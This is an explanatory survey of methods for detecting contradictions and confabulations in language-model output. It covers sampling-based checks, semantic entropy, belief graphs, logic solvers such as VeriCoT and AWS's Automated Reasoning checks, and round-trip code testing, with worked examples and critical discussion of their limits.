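Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT to find invented facts without consulting a database. They expected repeated samples to agree when a model had learned about a subject, and to diverge when it was making things up. They had GPT-3 write 238 short biographies in the style of Wikipedia, sampled 20 more versions of each, and compared every sentence of the original with every version. In one variant, an NLI model estimates the probability that the version contradicts the sentence. In another, a language model answers whether the version supports the sentence, and a "no" counts against the sentence. Each sentence's score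 is the average over its 20 comparisons.

Human annotators judged 73 per cent of the 1,908 sentences to be at least partly wrong. Averaged over each biography, the NLI scores correlated with the annotators' judgements at 0.74 and the language model's scores at 0.78. The best measure based on GPT-3's own word probabilities reached 0.58. The language-model method needed about 160 calls to check an average biography of eight sentences against 20 samples, but using four samples gave almost the same correlation, 0.76.

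The two variants test different relations. A sampled biography that never mentions a man's schooling neither supports nor contradicts a true sentence about his school, but the variant that checks for support counts the omission as evidence of an error. SelfCheckGPT therefore measures something closer to agreement than to logical consistency, and extends it from short answers to whole sentences. Because a sentence can contain both a true detail and a false one, *FactSelfCheck* (2025) compares single facts, such as "Dana – works at – the hospital".

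### Semantic entropy

A program can easily count matching answers when they are numbers, but two sentences may have the same meaning in different words. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed sorting answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Farquhar and colleagues developed the idea into a test for confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

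The method puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. It takes the answers one at a time, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. A system can estimate p(c) from the model's word probabilities, or simply use the share of sampled answers in the group.

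Suppose a model answers "Who had the key?" ten times, and six answers mean Dana, three mean Eli and one means Farah. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

Ten answers that all mean Dana have an entropy of 0, however they are worded. If the method treated ten different wordings as ten different answers, the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30. Mistakenly splitting the six answers that mean Dana into two groups of three would also raise the entropy in the example, from 0.90 to 1.31, although the model would be no less certain.

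Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, using ten samples per question. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one 79 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are now old. The method cannot detect an error that a model repeats in every sample, as its developers acknowledge.

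The grouping is imperfect. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes two correct accounts of what happens to heated ice that failed the entailment test because they presented the information in a different order. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with a human annotator's on three measures, each with a score of 1 for a perfect match. Scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 when a language model judged entailment, and from 0.61 to 0.89 when an NLI model did.

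The two BSkyB answers are also consistent with each other. Semantic entropy measures how far answers differ in meaning, and answers can differ without conflicting.

### Marking contradictions in a list of steps

A language model can also look for contradictions within a single piece of reasoning. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check in its benchmark of how well models find the best explanation for a set of facts, such as the culprit in a detective story. One language model splits the written reasoning into numbered steps. A judge model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then reads the whole list and marks any step that a later step contradicts, unless the tested model acknowledges or resolves the conflict. If the tested model notices its mistake and changes direction, the judge counts that separately as backtracking. The final measure is the share of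 steps with an unresolved contradiction.

This judge can in principle find conflicts that involve several steps, because it receives all the steps at once. For this measure, its instructions include only the steps and not the question, so it cannot detect when a step contradicts the facts of the case.

Across eight models, reasoning that led to a wrong answer contained more unresolved contradictions from the first steps than reasoning that led to a correct one. Salimi and colleagues call this the earliest sign in the reasoning that the answer will be wrong. The strength of this evidence depends on how accurate the judge is, and they report no systematic evaluation of it. They read random samples of its output and revised the instructions, but they don't give a false alarm rate or full figures for its agreement with people.

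One of the paper's examples gives some reason for doubt. The paper illustrates an early contradiction with seven sentences of reasoning that wrongly blame a character called Rusty for stealing a book. The reasoning concludes at the start that Rusty is guilty and interprets everything else to fit. That is a serious fault, but no sentence contradicts another. If the judge marked such passages as contradictory, the measure would partly reflect hasty conclusions.

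### What pairwise comparison misses, and what it costs

Even an NLI model that made no mistakes would label all three pairs of night-shift sentences neutral and pass the report, because any two of the sentences can be true together. For example, the rule about every nurse is compatible with "Dana had no key", since Dana might be a porter.

Pairwise comparison also produces false alarms, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of statements. A text with 20 statements has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If a judge wrongly reports a contradiction in 2 per cent of compatible pairs, a text with no contradictions will produce about four false reports (190 × 0.02 = 3.8). If the errors are independent, the chance of no false reports is only about 2 per cent. If one pair really conflicts and the judge finds it, the user has about five reports to read, only one of which is right. At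 the same error rate, a text with 40 compatible statements has 780 pairs and produces about 16 false reports.

Checking every group of three statements would catch the night-shift contradiction, but 20 statements make 1,140 such groups, so the same error rate would produce about 23 false reports. These checks would still miss any contradiction that appears only when four statements are considered together.

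### Belief graphs

A system can avoid testing every group of statements if it has a record of which ones bear on each other. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) had a language model supply those links itself. Their system, REFLEX, builds a "belief graph" of statements and the rules that connect them. A model counts as believing a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true.

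REFLEX begins with a multiple-choice question, such as which animal gives live birth, and turns each option into a statement, such as "giraffes give live birth" or "spiders give live birth". The model writes reasons that would together entail each statement, for example that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. REFLEX then asks the model whether each reason is true and whether the reasons entail the statement, and records how confident it is. It repeats this process for each reason, down to a fixed depth. REFLEX also adds the negation of each statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true, and a rule that one of the options should be correct. The resulting graph averaged more than 350 nodes per question.

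The model's answers usually conflict somewhere in such a graph, so a constraint solver looks for the revision with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for reversing an answer is the model's confidence in it, and the penalty for breaking a rule is the confidence in the rule. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 that every nurse on the shift had a key, 0.8 that Dana was one of those nurses, and 0.6 that she had no key. The rule that the first two claims entail that she had a key has a confidence of 0.95. The solver rejects "Dana had no key", for a penalty of 0.6. Because the rule connects all three claims, the solver finds a conflict that comparing them in pairs would miss. But if the model's confidence that Dana worked the shift had been 0.5, the solver would have rejected that claim instead. The solver rejects whatever the model was least confident in, which may not be the false claim.

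Kassner and colleagues measured consistency as the share of rules obeyed, among those whose reasons the system accepted. It rose by 8 to 11 percentage points on three sets of questions:

| Question set | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

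A large gain in consistency is unsurprising, because the solver is designed to reduce violations of the same rules that the score counts. Accuracy barely changed. The simplest rules also contributed most to the gain. Withholding the rules about statements and their negations from the solver lowered consistency on one set from 96.1 per cent to 90.4, while withholding the rules that linked reasons to conclusions lowered it to 93.8.

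Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30 per cent, the model had failed to produce an important rule, such as that a person with two lungs can survive losing one. In another 30 per cent, it held a false belief that the solver did not correct. About 10 per cent involved bad rules, often because the model confused "some" with "all". From "some animals catch their prey with trickery" and "a spider is a kind of animal", it concluded that spiders use trickery. Another 10 per cent or so involved ambiguity. For example, the model rejected mountain glaciers as a source that could always provide fresh water because it took "always" literally and glaciers will not always exist. The researchers suggest adding the question's context to each statement. Breaking a text into separate statements can remove the context that makes ordinary language attractive.

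### Coherence graphs

Huntsman and Thomas use a simpler structure, which psychologists and philosophers had built by hand. Each statement is a point in a graph. A language model joins two statements with an edge of weight +1 if they are related and consistent, or −1 if they are inconsistent, and leaves them unconnected if they are unrelated. An ordinary algorithm then divides the statements into an accepted set and a rejected set. The coherence of a division is minus the sum of the weights of the edges between the two sets, so the most coherent division separates statements that conflict and keeps together those that fit.

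Suppose an edge of −1 connects "Dana had a key" to "Dana had no key", and an edge of +1 connects "Dana had no key" to "Dana had to borrow Eli's key". Separating the first statement from the other two cuts only the negative edge, which gives a coherence of 1, the highest possible. The calculation does not determine which side to accept, because swapping the sides gives the same score. Huntsman and Thomas note that the usual solution is to prioritize direct observations over second-hand reports.

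A coherence graph can tolerate some false alarms, since several correct edges can outweigh a mistaken one. It needs only a verdict on each pair of statements, so unlike REFLEX, it doesn't require a model to write out its reasons. But because it only compares pairs, it cannot represent the night-shift contradiction. None of the three pairs has a negative edge, so the best division accepts all three statements. Huntsman and Thomas acknowledge that the classical method has no natural way to relate three or more statements at once, and describe a more general version that can. A person or program would still have to identify the groups of statements that conflict.

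### Larger sets, selected premises and graded scores

Salimi and colleagues avoid the pairwise problem by showing a judge all the statements together. This needs one call instead of 190, and the judge can combine any number of statements. Its accuracy depends on how well it keeps track of them. In the row of switches that He and colleagues describe, a judge that loses track of a single claim can only guess. Ling and colleagues found a more ordinary failure when they asked GPT-3.5 whether whole chains of reasoning contained a mistake. It called almost everything correct, so it approved 97 per cent of the valid chains but caught only 7 per cent of the faulty ones. Newer models are much better at reasoning, but a single verdict on a long text still gives a user little to check unless the judge also names the statements that conflict.

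Ling and colleagues addressed this by selecting the relevant premises first. In their Natural Program format, a model numbers the facts in the question and begins each step of its reasoning with the numbers of the facts and earlier steps it relies on. A checker then receives one step at a time, with only those premises. On balanced sets of valid and faulty reasoning, this raised accuracy from 52 to 69 per cent. Part of the improvement came from checking steps separately, since the same procedure with all the premises reached 57 per cent.

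The new method still caught only 54 per cent of the faulty reasoning, and it wrongly rejected 15 per cent of the valid chains. Some rejections had more to do with the citations than with the reasoning. In one problem, a model correctly subtracted 0.35 inches of rain from 0.81 but cited only the premise that contained the first number. The checker also missed cases where a model misread the question. When asked how many pennies Melanie had, a model converted her ten quarters into 250 pennies, and every later step followed logically from that mistake.

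Selecting premises is harder when the aim is to find contradictions in a text that wasn't written in this format. The selector must recognise that a rule about every nurse is relevant to Dana before it can give the judge the night-shift sentences together. If it leaves one out, the remaining sentences are consistent and the judge finds no contradiction.

A judge that grades consistency from 0 to 10 lets a user read the worst cases first, and averaging several grades reduces the effect of chance errors. Grades also suit answers that overlap in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes Kernel Language Entropy, a generalisation of semantic entropy that replaces separate groups with a graph of weighted links, so it can treat "1998" and "1 October 1998" as related without calling them equivalent. Scoring how similar two sentences are is a cruder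 method and a risky way to find contradictions, because "Dana had a key" and "Dana had no key" differ only in the word that makes them contradictory.

Averaging pairwise grades can't reliably reveal a conflict that is absent from every pair. Huntsman and colleagues tried a set much like the night-shift sentences: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. GPT-4 sometimes gave the first and third claims a consistency rating of only 5, explaining that together they might imply a red sky on earth. The researchers treat this low rating as a sign of the conflict among all three claims. But the first and third claims are consistent with each other, and GPT-4 would presumably rate them just as low in a text that never mentioned a blue sky. The researchers also propose combining local ratings into a global verdict using sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics about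 when local information fits together into a whole, but they outline the method without testing it on real documents.

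## The case for translating reasoning into logic

A solver checks all the formulas together without losing track of any, however many interact. A judge that reads fifty statements at once may lose track of one, and a judge that reads them in pairs will miss a conflict that arises only among three. The solver also gives the same verdict each time, and anyone can rerun the check. If the formulas conflict, it can return a group that cannot all be true, called an unsatisfiable core, so a user knows which claims to look at.

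*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which only a deterministic calculation remains once the translation into logic is correct. A language model used as a judge can make errors rare but cannot eliminate them, so *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) argues that even a system with an excellent translator should leave the final verdict to a solver or proof checker.

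### The night-shift sentences as formulas

A translator could turn the three night-shift sentences into these formulas:

1. ∀x ((Nurse(x) ∧ Shift(x)) → Key(x))
2. Nurse(dana) ∧ Shift(dana)
3. ¬Key(dana)

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". Formula 1 therefore reads "for every x, if x is a nurse and x worked the night shift, then x had a key".

The formulas involve three atomic claims about Dana, that she is a nurse, that she worked the shift and that she had a key. Each is true or false, which gives eight combinations. Formula 2 eliminates the six in which she wasn't a nurse or didn't work the shift. Of the remaining two, formula 1 eliminates the one in which she had no key, and formula 3 eliminates the one in which she had one. No combination is left, so the set is unsatisfiable. Facts about other people can't change this, because one of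 the eight combinations holds in every possible situation. Dropping any one formula leaves at least one combination, so the core consists of all three.

Solvers work out what must follow from the formulas, make a guess when nothing more follows, and go back if the guess fails. This avoids listing every combination of truth values, which for fifty atomic claims would number more than a quadrillion. A SAT solver handles only claims that are true or false, while an SMT solver also handles numbers and other structures. Most of the systems below use Z3, an SMT solver.

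No program can check the consistency of every set of formulas that contains "every" and "some", so a solver sometimes runs out of time or returns "unknown". Many systems therefore restrict the kinds of formula they accept.

### Two queries

To check a piece of reasoning, a program keeps a set of accepted formulas, S. For each new step, F, it uses the solver to check separately whether the formulas in S can all be true together with F and whether they can all be true together with "not F". If they cannot all be true with "not F", S entails F.

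| Can S and F be true together? | Can S and "not F"? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | S entails F |
| No | Yes | S contradicts F |
| Yes | Yes | F is possible but does not follow |
| No | No | S is already inconsistent |

If S contains formulas 1 and 2, it entails "Dana had a key" and contradicts "Dana had no key". It leaves open whether Dana had a torch.

A program that checks only entailment would accept any step if the premises S were inconsistent. *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) guards against this by checking the premises for contradictions before testing a conclusion. Because it lets a language model add common knowledge to the premises, it also rejects any translation that lists the conclusion among those additions.

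### VeriCoT: checking finished reasoning

Written reasoning rarely includes everything it relies on, and a strict entailment test would fail most of it. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, built a checker that looks for the missing premises. A language model translates each step into a formula, reusing the vocabulary of earlier steps where it can and defining new terms where it can't. VeriCoT starts with no accepted formulas and deals with each step as follows:

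- If the model cannot translate the step after several attempts, VeriCoT reports it as untranslatable and moves on.
- If the accepted formulas contradict the step, VeriCoT reports a contradiction and leaves the step out of the accepted set.
- If they entail the step, VeriCoT accepts it.
- If they do neither, the model proposes supporting premises from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT discards any that conflict with the accepted set. If the rest are enough to entail the step, it accepts them along with the step, and otherwise it reports the step as ungrounded.

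In the researchers' example, a document states that children qualify for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The first step of the reasoning, that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, is given in the question. The second step, that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023, doesn't follow from this alone, so the model adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The third step, that a child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies, follows from the document's broader rule. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies needs no further premises.

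Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the reasoning had said "at most 15" instead of "at most 18". But the premise they supply sets only an upper limit of 18. A 14-year-old satisfies both limits, so the solver would find the two claims compatible and the step would be ungrounded, not contradictory. A contradiction would also require a lower limit, such as the premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the year of birth, minus one. Human readers can easily fill small gaps like this without noticing.

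A real contradiction arose in reasoning about a biomedical question, whether certain channels in cell membranes could deliver drugs. The reasoning included the claim that the channels admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and, later, the claim that they admit large therapeutic molecules. These claims contradict each other only when combined with a premise VeriCoT had added, that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons.

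In one logic puzzle, the model correctly noted that the mouse eats the tiger but added that nothing else eats anything, which was false because the puzzle also says that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT labeled this step ungrounded, apparently because it had not yet collected the fact about the rabbit. The error VeriCoT reports can therefore depend on which premises it has already collected.

The untranslatable example was a remark, in a tax question, that "there might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT's logic cannot express "might". The model passed the check by deleting the remark, which the answer didn't need. In other cases, deleting a caveat could remove something the reader should know.

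A solver also can't check whether a supplied premise is true. VeriCoT can use another language model to judge this, and in the tests that model found 84 to 93 per cent of the common-sense premises acceptable. Most of what VeriCoT can check nevertheless depends on the premises. This table shows, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model), the share of reasoning chains in which every step passed.

| Questions | No premises supplied | Premises supplied | After the model revised failed chains |
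|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 3.3% | 45.2% | 60.1% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 2.9% | 25.3% | 33.4% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 0.6% | 15.2% | 25.2% |

Even with premises, most chains failed, usually because of an ungrounded step. The pass rate doesn't distinguish failures caused by bad reasoning from those caused by a weak translator or premise finder. *Prove What You Can* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. Its system leaves out any step it cannot translate or prove, rather than counting it against the model, and reports the share of steps it could validate.

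### LogicTrack: checking during the reasoning

VeriCoT checks the reasoning only after the model has finished, when one bad step may already have spoiled everything after it. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step before the model writes the next. The model must state the premises it is using, any background assumptions, and its new conclusion. A second model translates these into formulas, and Z3 tests whether the premises and assumptions entail the conclusion.

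Each step receives a score:

score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

where λ sets the relative weight of the two parts. Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the problem or from earlier conclusions, the assumptions are acceptable, and all of them can be true together. Otherwise it is 0. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows, and 0 if the solver refutes it or the translation keeps failing. If the solver cannot settle the matter, the step gets partial credit.

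LogicTrack accepts a step that scores at least 0.8, as long as the average score so far is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it returns feedback on the error to the model and has it rewrite the step. If two rewrites fail, LogicTrack accepts the best version so that the reasoning can continue. A finished chain can therefore contain steps that failed the check.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of reasoning problems. With GPT-4o-mini, the average share of steps that failed the check fell from 37 to 19 per cent, and the share of problems with a correct answer and no failed steps rose from 22 to 47 per cent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of failed steps fell from 63 to 55 per cent overall but rose on three of the eight sets, including from 55 to 68 per cent on tax law. The same kind of check guided the rewriting and scored the result, so some of the improvement may come from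 steps that are easier to translate rather than better reasoning.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a solver-based checker for companies whose chatbots answer questions about rules, such as who can get a refund. AWS announced the checker's general release in August 2025, in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, and promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow a company's rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how the checker works and how well it did in tests.

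The system translates the company's policy in advance. A language model turns each passage into variables and rules, and a program merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. The company's staff can then read the rules in structured English, try them on test questions and correct them. This review matters because policies often state a rule in one place and its exceptions in another. Ryanair's refund policy denies refunds to passengers who miss a flight that operated, but later makes exceptions, such as for passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic translation turned both into strict rules, so these passengers were both entitled and not entitled to a refund. When a test question described such a passenger, the system reported the situation as impossible and listed the two rules responsible.

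Once the policy is ready, three language models separately translate each question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver compares the translations by meaning, so two formulas that look different but are equivalent count as agreement. The confidence in a translation is the share of the three that entail it, ignoring any that do so only because they contradict its premises. By default, all three must agree before the system checks the answer against the policy. It can return seven findings:

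| Finding | When the system returns it |
|---|---|
| Valid | The policy and the premises entail the answer |
| Invalid | They contradict the answer |
| Satisfiable | The answer could be true or false |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the translations agree |
| No translations | The policy's vocabulary cannot express the text |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long |

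The system gives no verdict on an answer when it cannot translate the answer into logic, when the text is too long, or when the translations disagree. AWS's user documentation page *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* describes the last case as a deliberate choice to avoid a verdict that might be wrong.

In one example, a solver caught a mistake that two language models missed. A pensioner with $35.40 asks whether she can visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot replies that she can't afford it. The ticket costs $35.75 including tax with the usual senior discount, but the park also sells credits at 60 cents each that are worth a dollar towards the fee. Buying 15 credits reduces her discount but still brings the total down to $35.34. The solver found this combination and returned "satisfiable" instead of "valid". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved the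 chatbot's reply when the researchers gave them the same problem.

An and colleagues, almost all of whom work for AWS, report a soundness of 99.4 per cent. They tested the system three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies, and it wrongly approved an answer in 10 of the 1,689 decisions. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a system that never approved anything would score 100 per cent. This system gave only 179 approvals, about one in eighteen of them wrong, and failed to approve 85 per cent of the valid answers. An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that a wrong approval does more harm than sending a good answer back for revision or to a human.

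Their results also allow a comparison with a language model that judged the answers directly:

| Method | Answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong | Share of valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, three matching translations | 179 | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Solver, one translation | 344 | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 671 | 7.3% | 55.0% |

With a single translation, the solver's approvals were no more reliable than the language model's, and the solver approved about half as many valid answers. Requiring three translations to agree made its approvals more reliable. Requiring three language-model judges to agree helped less, and 7.6 per cent of their approvals were still wrong. Most of the system's advantage in this test therefore came from comparing translations, which is possible only because the translations are formulas.

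The test may understate what the system can do, because nobody had reviewed the translated policies. Several hours spent reviewing the Ryanair policy raised the number of valid answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and eliminated both wrong approvals, although the reviewers had used about two-thirds of the test questions while making their corrections. On the other hand, AWS has not released its version of the main data set, and the researchers made most of the wrong answers by mechanically altering right ones, which may be easier to catch than mistakes chatbots make on their own.

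### Contradictions across a set of questions

A solver can also compare a model's answers to different questions, without a special rule for each combination. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, from April 2026, tests this on 390 "case files", such as schedules or access rules. A model reads the facts of a case and answers roughly five related questions, labelling one statement for each as entailed, contradicted or unknown.

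The same model turns its labels into commitments. If it labels "Dana had a key" as entailed, the commitment is Key(dana); if contradicted, the commitment is ¬Key(dana). The label "unknown" creates no commitment. After each answer, a solver tests whether the facts of the case and the commitments so far can all be true together.

The main measure is the share of question sets that are consistent from start to finish. A second, the revision cost, is the average number of commitments that would have to change to make a set consistent. A third is how often a new answer makes a consistent set inconsistent.

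When an answer causes a contradiction, the simpler version of the method changes it to "unknown". The fuller version tries to repair the set. The solver identifies the commitments that conflict, and the model revises its latest answer or, if that isn't enough, withdraws as few earlier ones as possible. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1:

| Method | Consistent sets | Correct answers | Revision cost |
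|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 56% | 80% | 1.9 |
| Most common of 20 answers | 63% | 86% | 1.6 |
| Solver check | 88% | 82% | 0.6 |
| Solver check and repair | 94% | 85% | 0.3 |

Taking the most common of 20 answers gave the highest accuracy, but more than a third of the sets still contained a contradiction because the voting treats each question separately. It took 2.75 times as long as answering directly, while checking and repair took 1.55 times as long. The large gain in consistency from checking and repair is partly built into the method, as with REFLEX's belief graphs, so the rise in accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent is more informative.

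The paper's numbers should be treated with some caution. A second table reports different figures for DeepSeek-R1's direct answers, 68 per cent accuracy and 62 per cent consistency, and the paper does not explain the difference. The stable share of "unknown" answers, which seemed to rule out evasion, is also puzzling. If the simpler method made nearly a third of the sets consistent by changing at least one answer in five to "unknown", that share should have risen by about six percentage points, but it rose by one at most.

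### Reasoning from premises that conflict

Contradictions can't always be repaired. A large medical database will contain some that nobody has found or knows how to resolve, and a program that ignores them can go badly wrong, because in classical logic a contradiction entails every claim. Suppose an incident report contains both "Dana had a key" and "Dana had no key". The first statement implies that either Dana had a key or the hospital is on the Moon. The second rules out Dana having a key, so the hospital must be on the Moon.

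A report that contradicts itself entails every claim, which logicians call explosion. A solver can confirm this without deriving each claim step by step. To test whether the report entails that the hospital is on the Moon, the solver searches for a situation in which the report is true and the hospital is not on the Moon. No situation makes the report true, so the search fails and the solver confirms the entailment.

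Paraconsistent logics change the rules of inference so that a contradiction doesn't imply every other claim. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, use one in which a claim can be true, false, both or neither. A language model checks whether it can verify each atomic claim and, separately, whether it can refute it. If it can do both, the claim is a "glut", and if it can do neither, the claim is a "gap". When "Dana had a key" is a glut, it still counts as true despite the evidence against it. "Dana had a key or the hospital is on the Moon" can then be true because of the key alone, so it doesn't follow that the hospital is on the Moon.

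In a demonstration, a user told the system that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human, and it inferred that Socrates is mortal. The user then added that Socrates is a pig. GPT-4o refuted this, so the system recorded the claim as a glut (both true and false) and kept its other conclusions.

Allen and colleagues also built a medical example with 228 statements, including deliberately false rules such as "benzodiazepines are not addictive". The system inferred 712 more statements and flagged 92 gluts, 25 of which concerned opioids that it had inferred to be non-addictive. A classical reasoner could have derived any statement at all from the same set. The example shows that the method can keep contradictions from spreading, but not how many false alarms it would raise in a real database, where the errors are not deliberate.

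The language model's own inconsistency could cause many of those alarms. On two sets of factual questions with known answers, six models from 2024 and 2025 labelled about 30 per cent of the proposed answers as both verifiable and refutable. When the system set aside these answers (gluts) and those labelled as neither (gaps), its remaining verdicts were more accurate than ordinary true-or-false judgements but covered only about half the questions.

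A logic that prevents a contradiction from implying everything also loses some useful inferences. Someone who learns that either Dana or Eli had the key, and that Dana didn't, would normally conclude that Eli had it. The argument that concluded the hospital was on the Moon has the same form, so a logic that blocks that argument cannot always allow the inference about Eli.

### A correct verdict on the wrong formula

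The main objection to all these systems is that a solver checks only the formulas it receives. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) notes that a translation can omit a premise, reverse an entailment, add conflicting assumptions or encode a different problem. The solver may then give a correct result for formulas that misrepresent the original reasoning.

For example, a translator might turn "Every nurse on the night shift had a key" into the formula for "Everyone with a key was a nurse on the night shift":

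∀x (Key(x) → (Nurse(x) ∧ Shift(x)))

This formula can be true even if Dana was a nurse on the shift and had no key. The solver would correctly report that the three formulas are consistent, leading the user to conclude wrongly that the three sentences are consistent too.

A translation can also be accurate but incomplete. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* that a chain of reasoning can be unsound even if every formula passes, because the formulas may leave out part of the argument. Feng and colleagues likewise say that VeriCoT can prove that the formulas follow from the premises, but not that the original reasoning or the premises are correct.

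Developers have tried to catch bad translations before they reach the solver. Amazon's system compares three translations, which helps only if the translators don't all make the same mistake. *SymDiag* (2026) describes a system that produces a formal translation and a critical restatement of each step, and flags the step if the two point to incompatible formulas.

FoVer's results suggest that the problem depends heavily on the text. On ProofWriter's logic puzzles, which use short, regular sentences, GPT-4o's accuracy was 95.5 per cent with FoVer and 43.5 per cent when it reasoned in ordinary language. When GPT-4o judged reasoning that other models had written about general-knowledge questions, FoVer reduced its accuracy on one set from 79.2 to 59.2 per cent and raised it on another from 55.0 to 74.2 per cent.

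## The case for checking through code

A mistranslated formula is hard for a reader to notice. Code is easier to inspect because anyone can run it and see what it does. Programs that look nothing alike may return the same outputs, and a one-character difference may change what a program returns, so a checker can compare programs by their behaviour and ignore how they are written.

Running code can also help compare descriptions. Suppose a model turns two descriptions of a task into programs, and the programs return different lists of nurses for the same rota. Either the descriptions mean different things or the model mistranslated at least one of them.

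### Testing and proof

Running two programs on a sample of inputs can reveal a difference between them but can't show that they always agree. A test of 299 randomly chosen inputs has at least a 95 per cent chance of exposing a difference that affects at least 1 per cent of inputs, but it will almost certainly miss one that affects one input in a million.

A proof of equivalence covers every input, but no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Suppose program A returns 1 immediately, while program B runs another program, P, and returns 1 when P finishes. A and B are equivalent exactly when P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every P, so no program can decide equivalence for every pair. Tools can still prove that many pairs are equivalent, but a failed proof attempt does not show that the programs differ.

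The same choice arises when a developer writes down what a program should do. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a range from tests, which cover part of a program's behaviour and only require running it, to logical contracts, which cover more but require a proof.

### Round trips between descriptions and programs

*Beyond Accuracy* (Min, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced IdentityChain, an early consistency check for code. A model writes a program from a task description. It then describes its own program, writes a second program from that description, and continues for five rounds. At each round, IdentityChain runs the old and new programs on the same test inputs and compares their outputs, including the full text of any error messages. It compares outputs rather than pass/fail results because two programs can fail the same test in different ways.

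The model counts as consistent on a task if the outputs match in every round. After the first program, the researchers replaced the function's name with "func" so the model could not work out the task from a name like "has_close_elements".

They tested versions of GPT, Gemini, Code Llama and StarCoder from 2023 and early 2024. These are some of the results on HumanEvalPlus, a set of short Python problems:

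| Model | First program correct | Consistent for five rounds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.0% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4 | 74.8% | 76.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 40.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 54.6% | 27.6% | 20.2% |

GPT-4 was only 3 points more accurate than GPT-3.5 but 26 points more consistent, and GPT-4 Turbo was more accurate than GPT-4 but less consistent. The last two columns show that GPT-4 was consistent on 76.1 per cent of the problems but both consistent and correct on 63.8 per cent, so about one in six of its consistent chains began with a wrong program and preserved the mistake.

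The researchers used inconsistent chains to find that models often described what a program did when a condition held but left out what it did otherwise, and that they overlooked the types of data a program accepted. But matching outputs are only a moderate guide to whether a description is faithful. For GPT-3.5's first descriptions, they correlated with human judgements at 0.46, compared with 0.29 for checking whether the two programs' text was identical.

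In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024), a model describes a section of a working program in at most 128 characters. The researchers delete the section, and the model rewrites it from the description and the surrounding code. The new version passes if the program still passes its existing tests. In one case, the original code read the oldest item in a list, while the rewritten code removed it. The list would have dropped that item anyway, so the program behaved the same and passed, although comparing the text of the two versions would have shown a difference.

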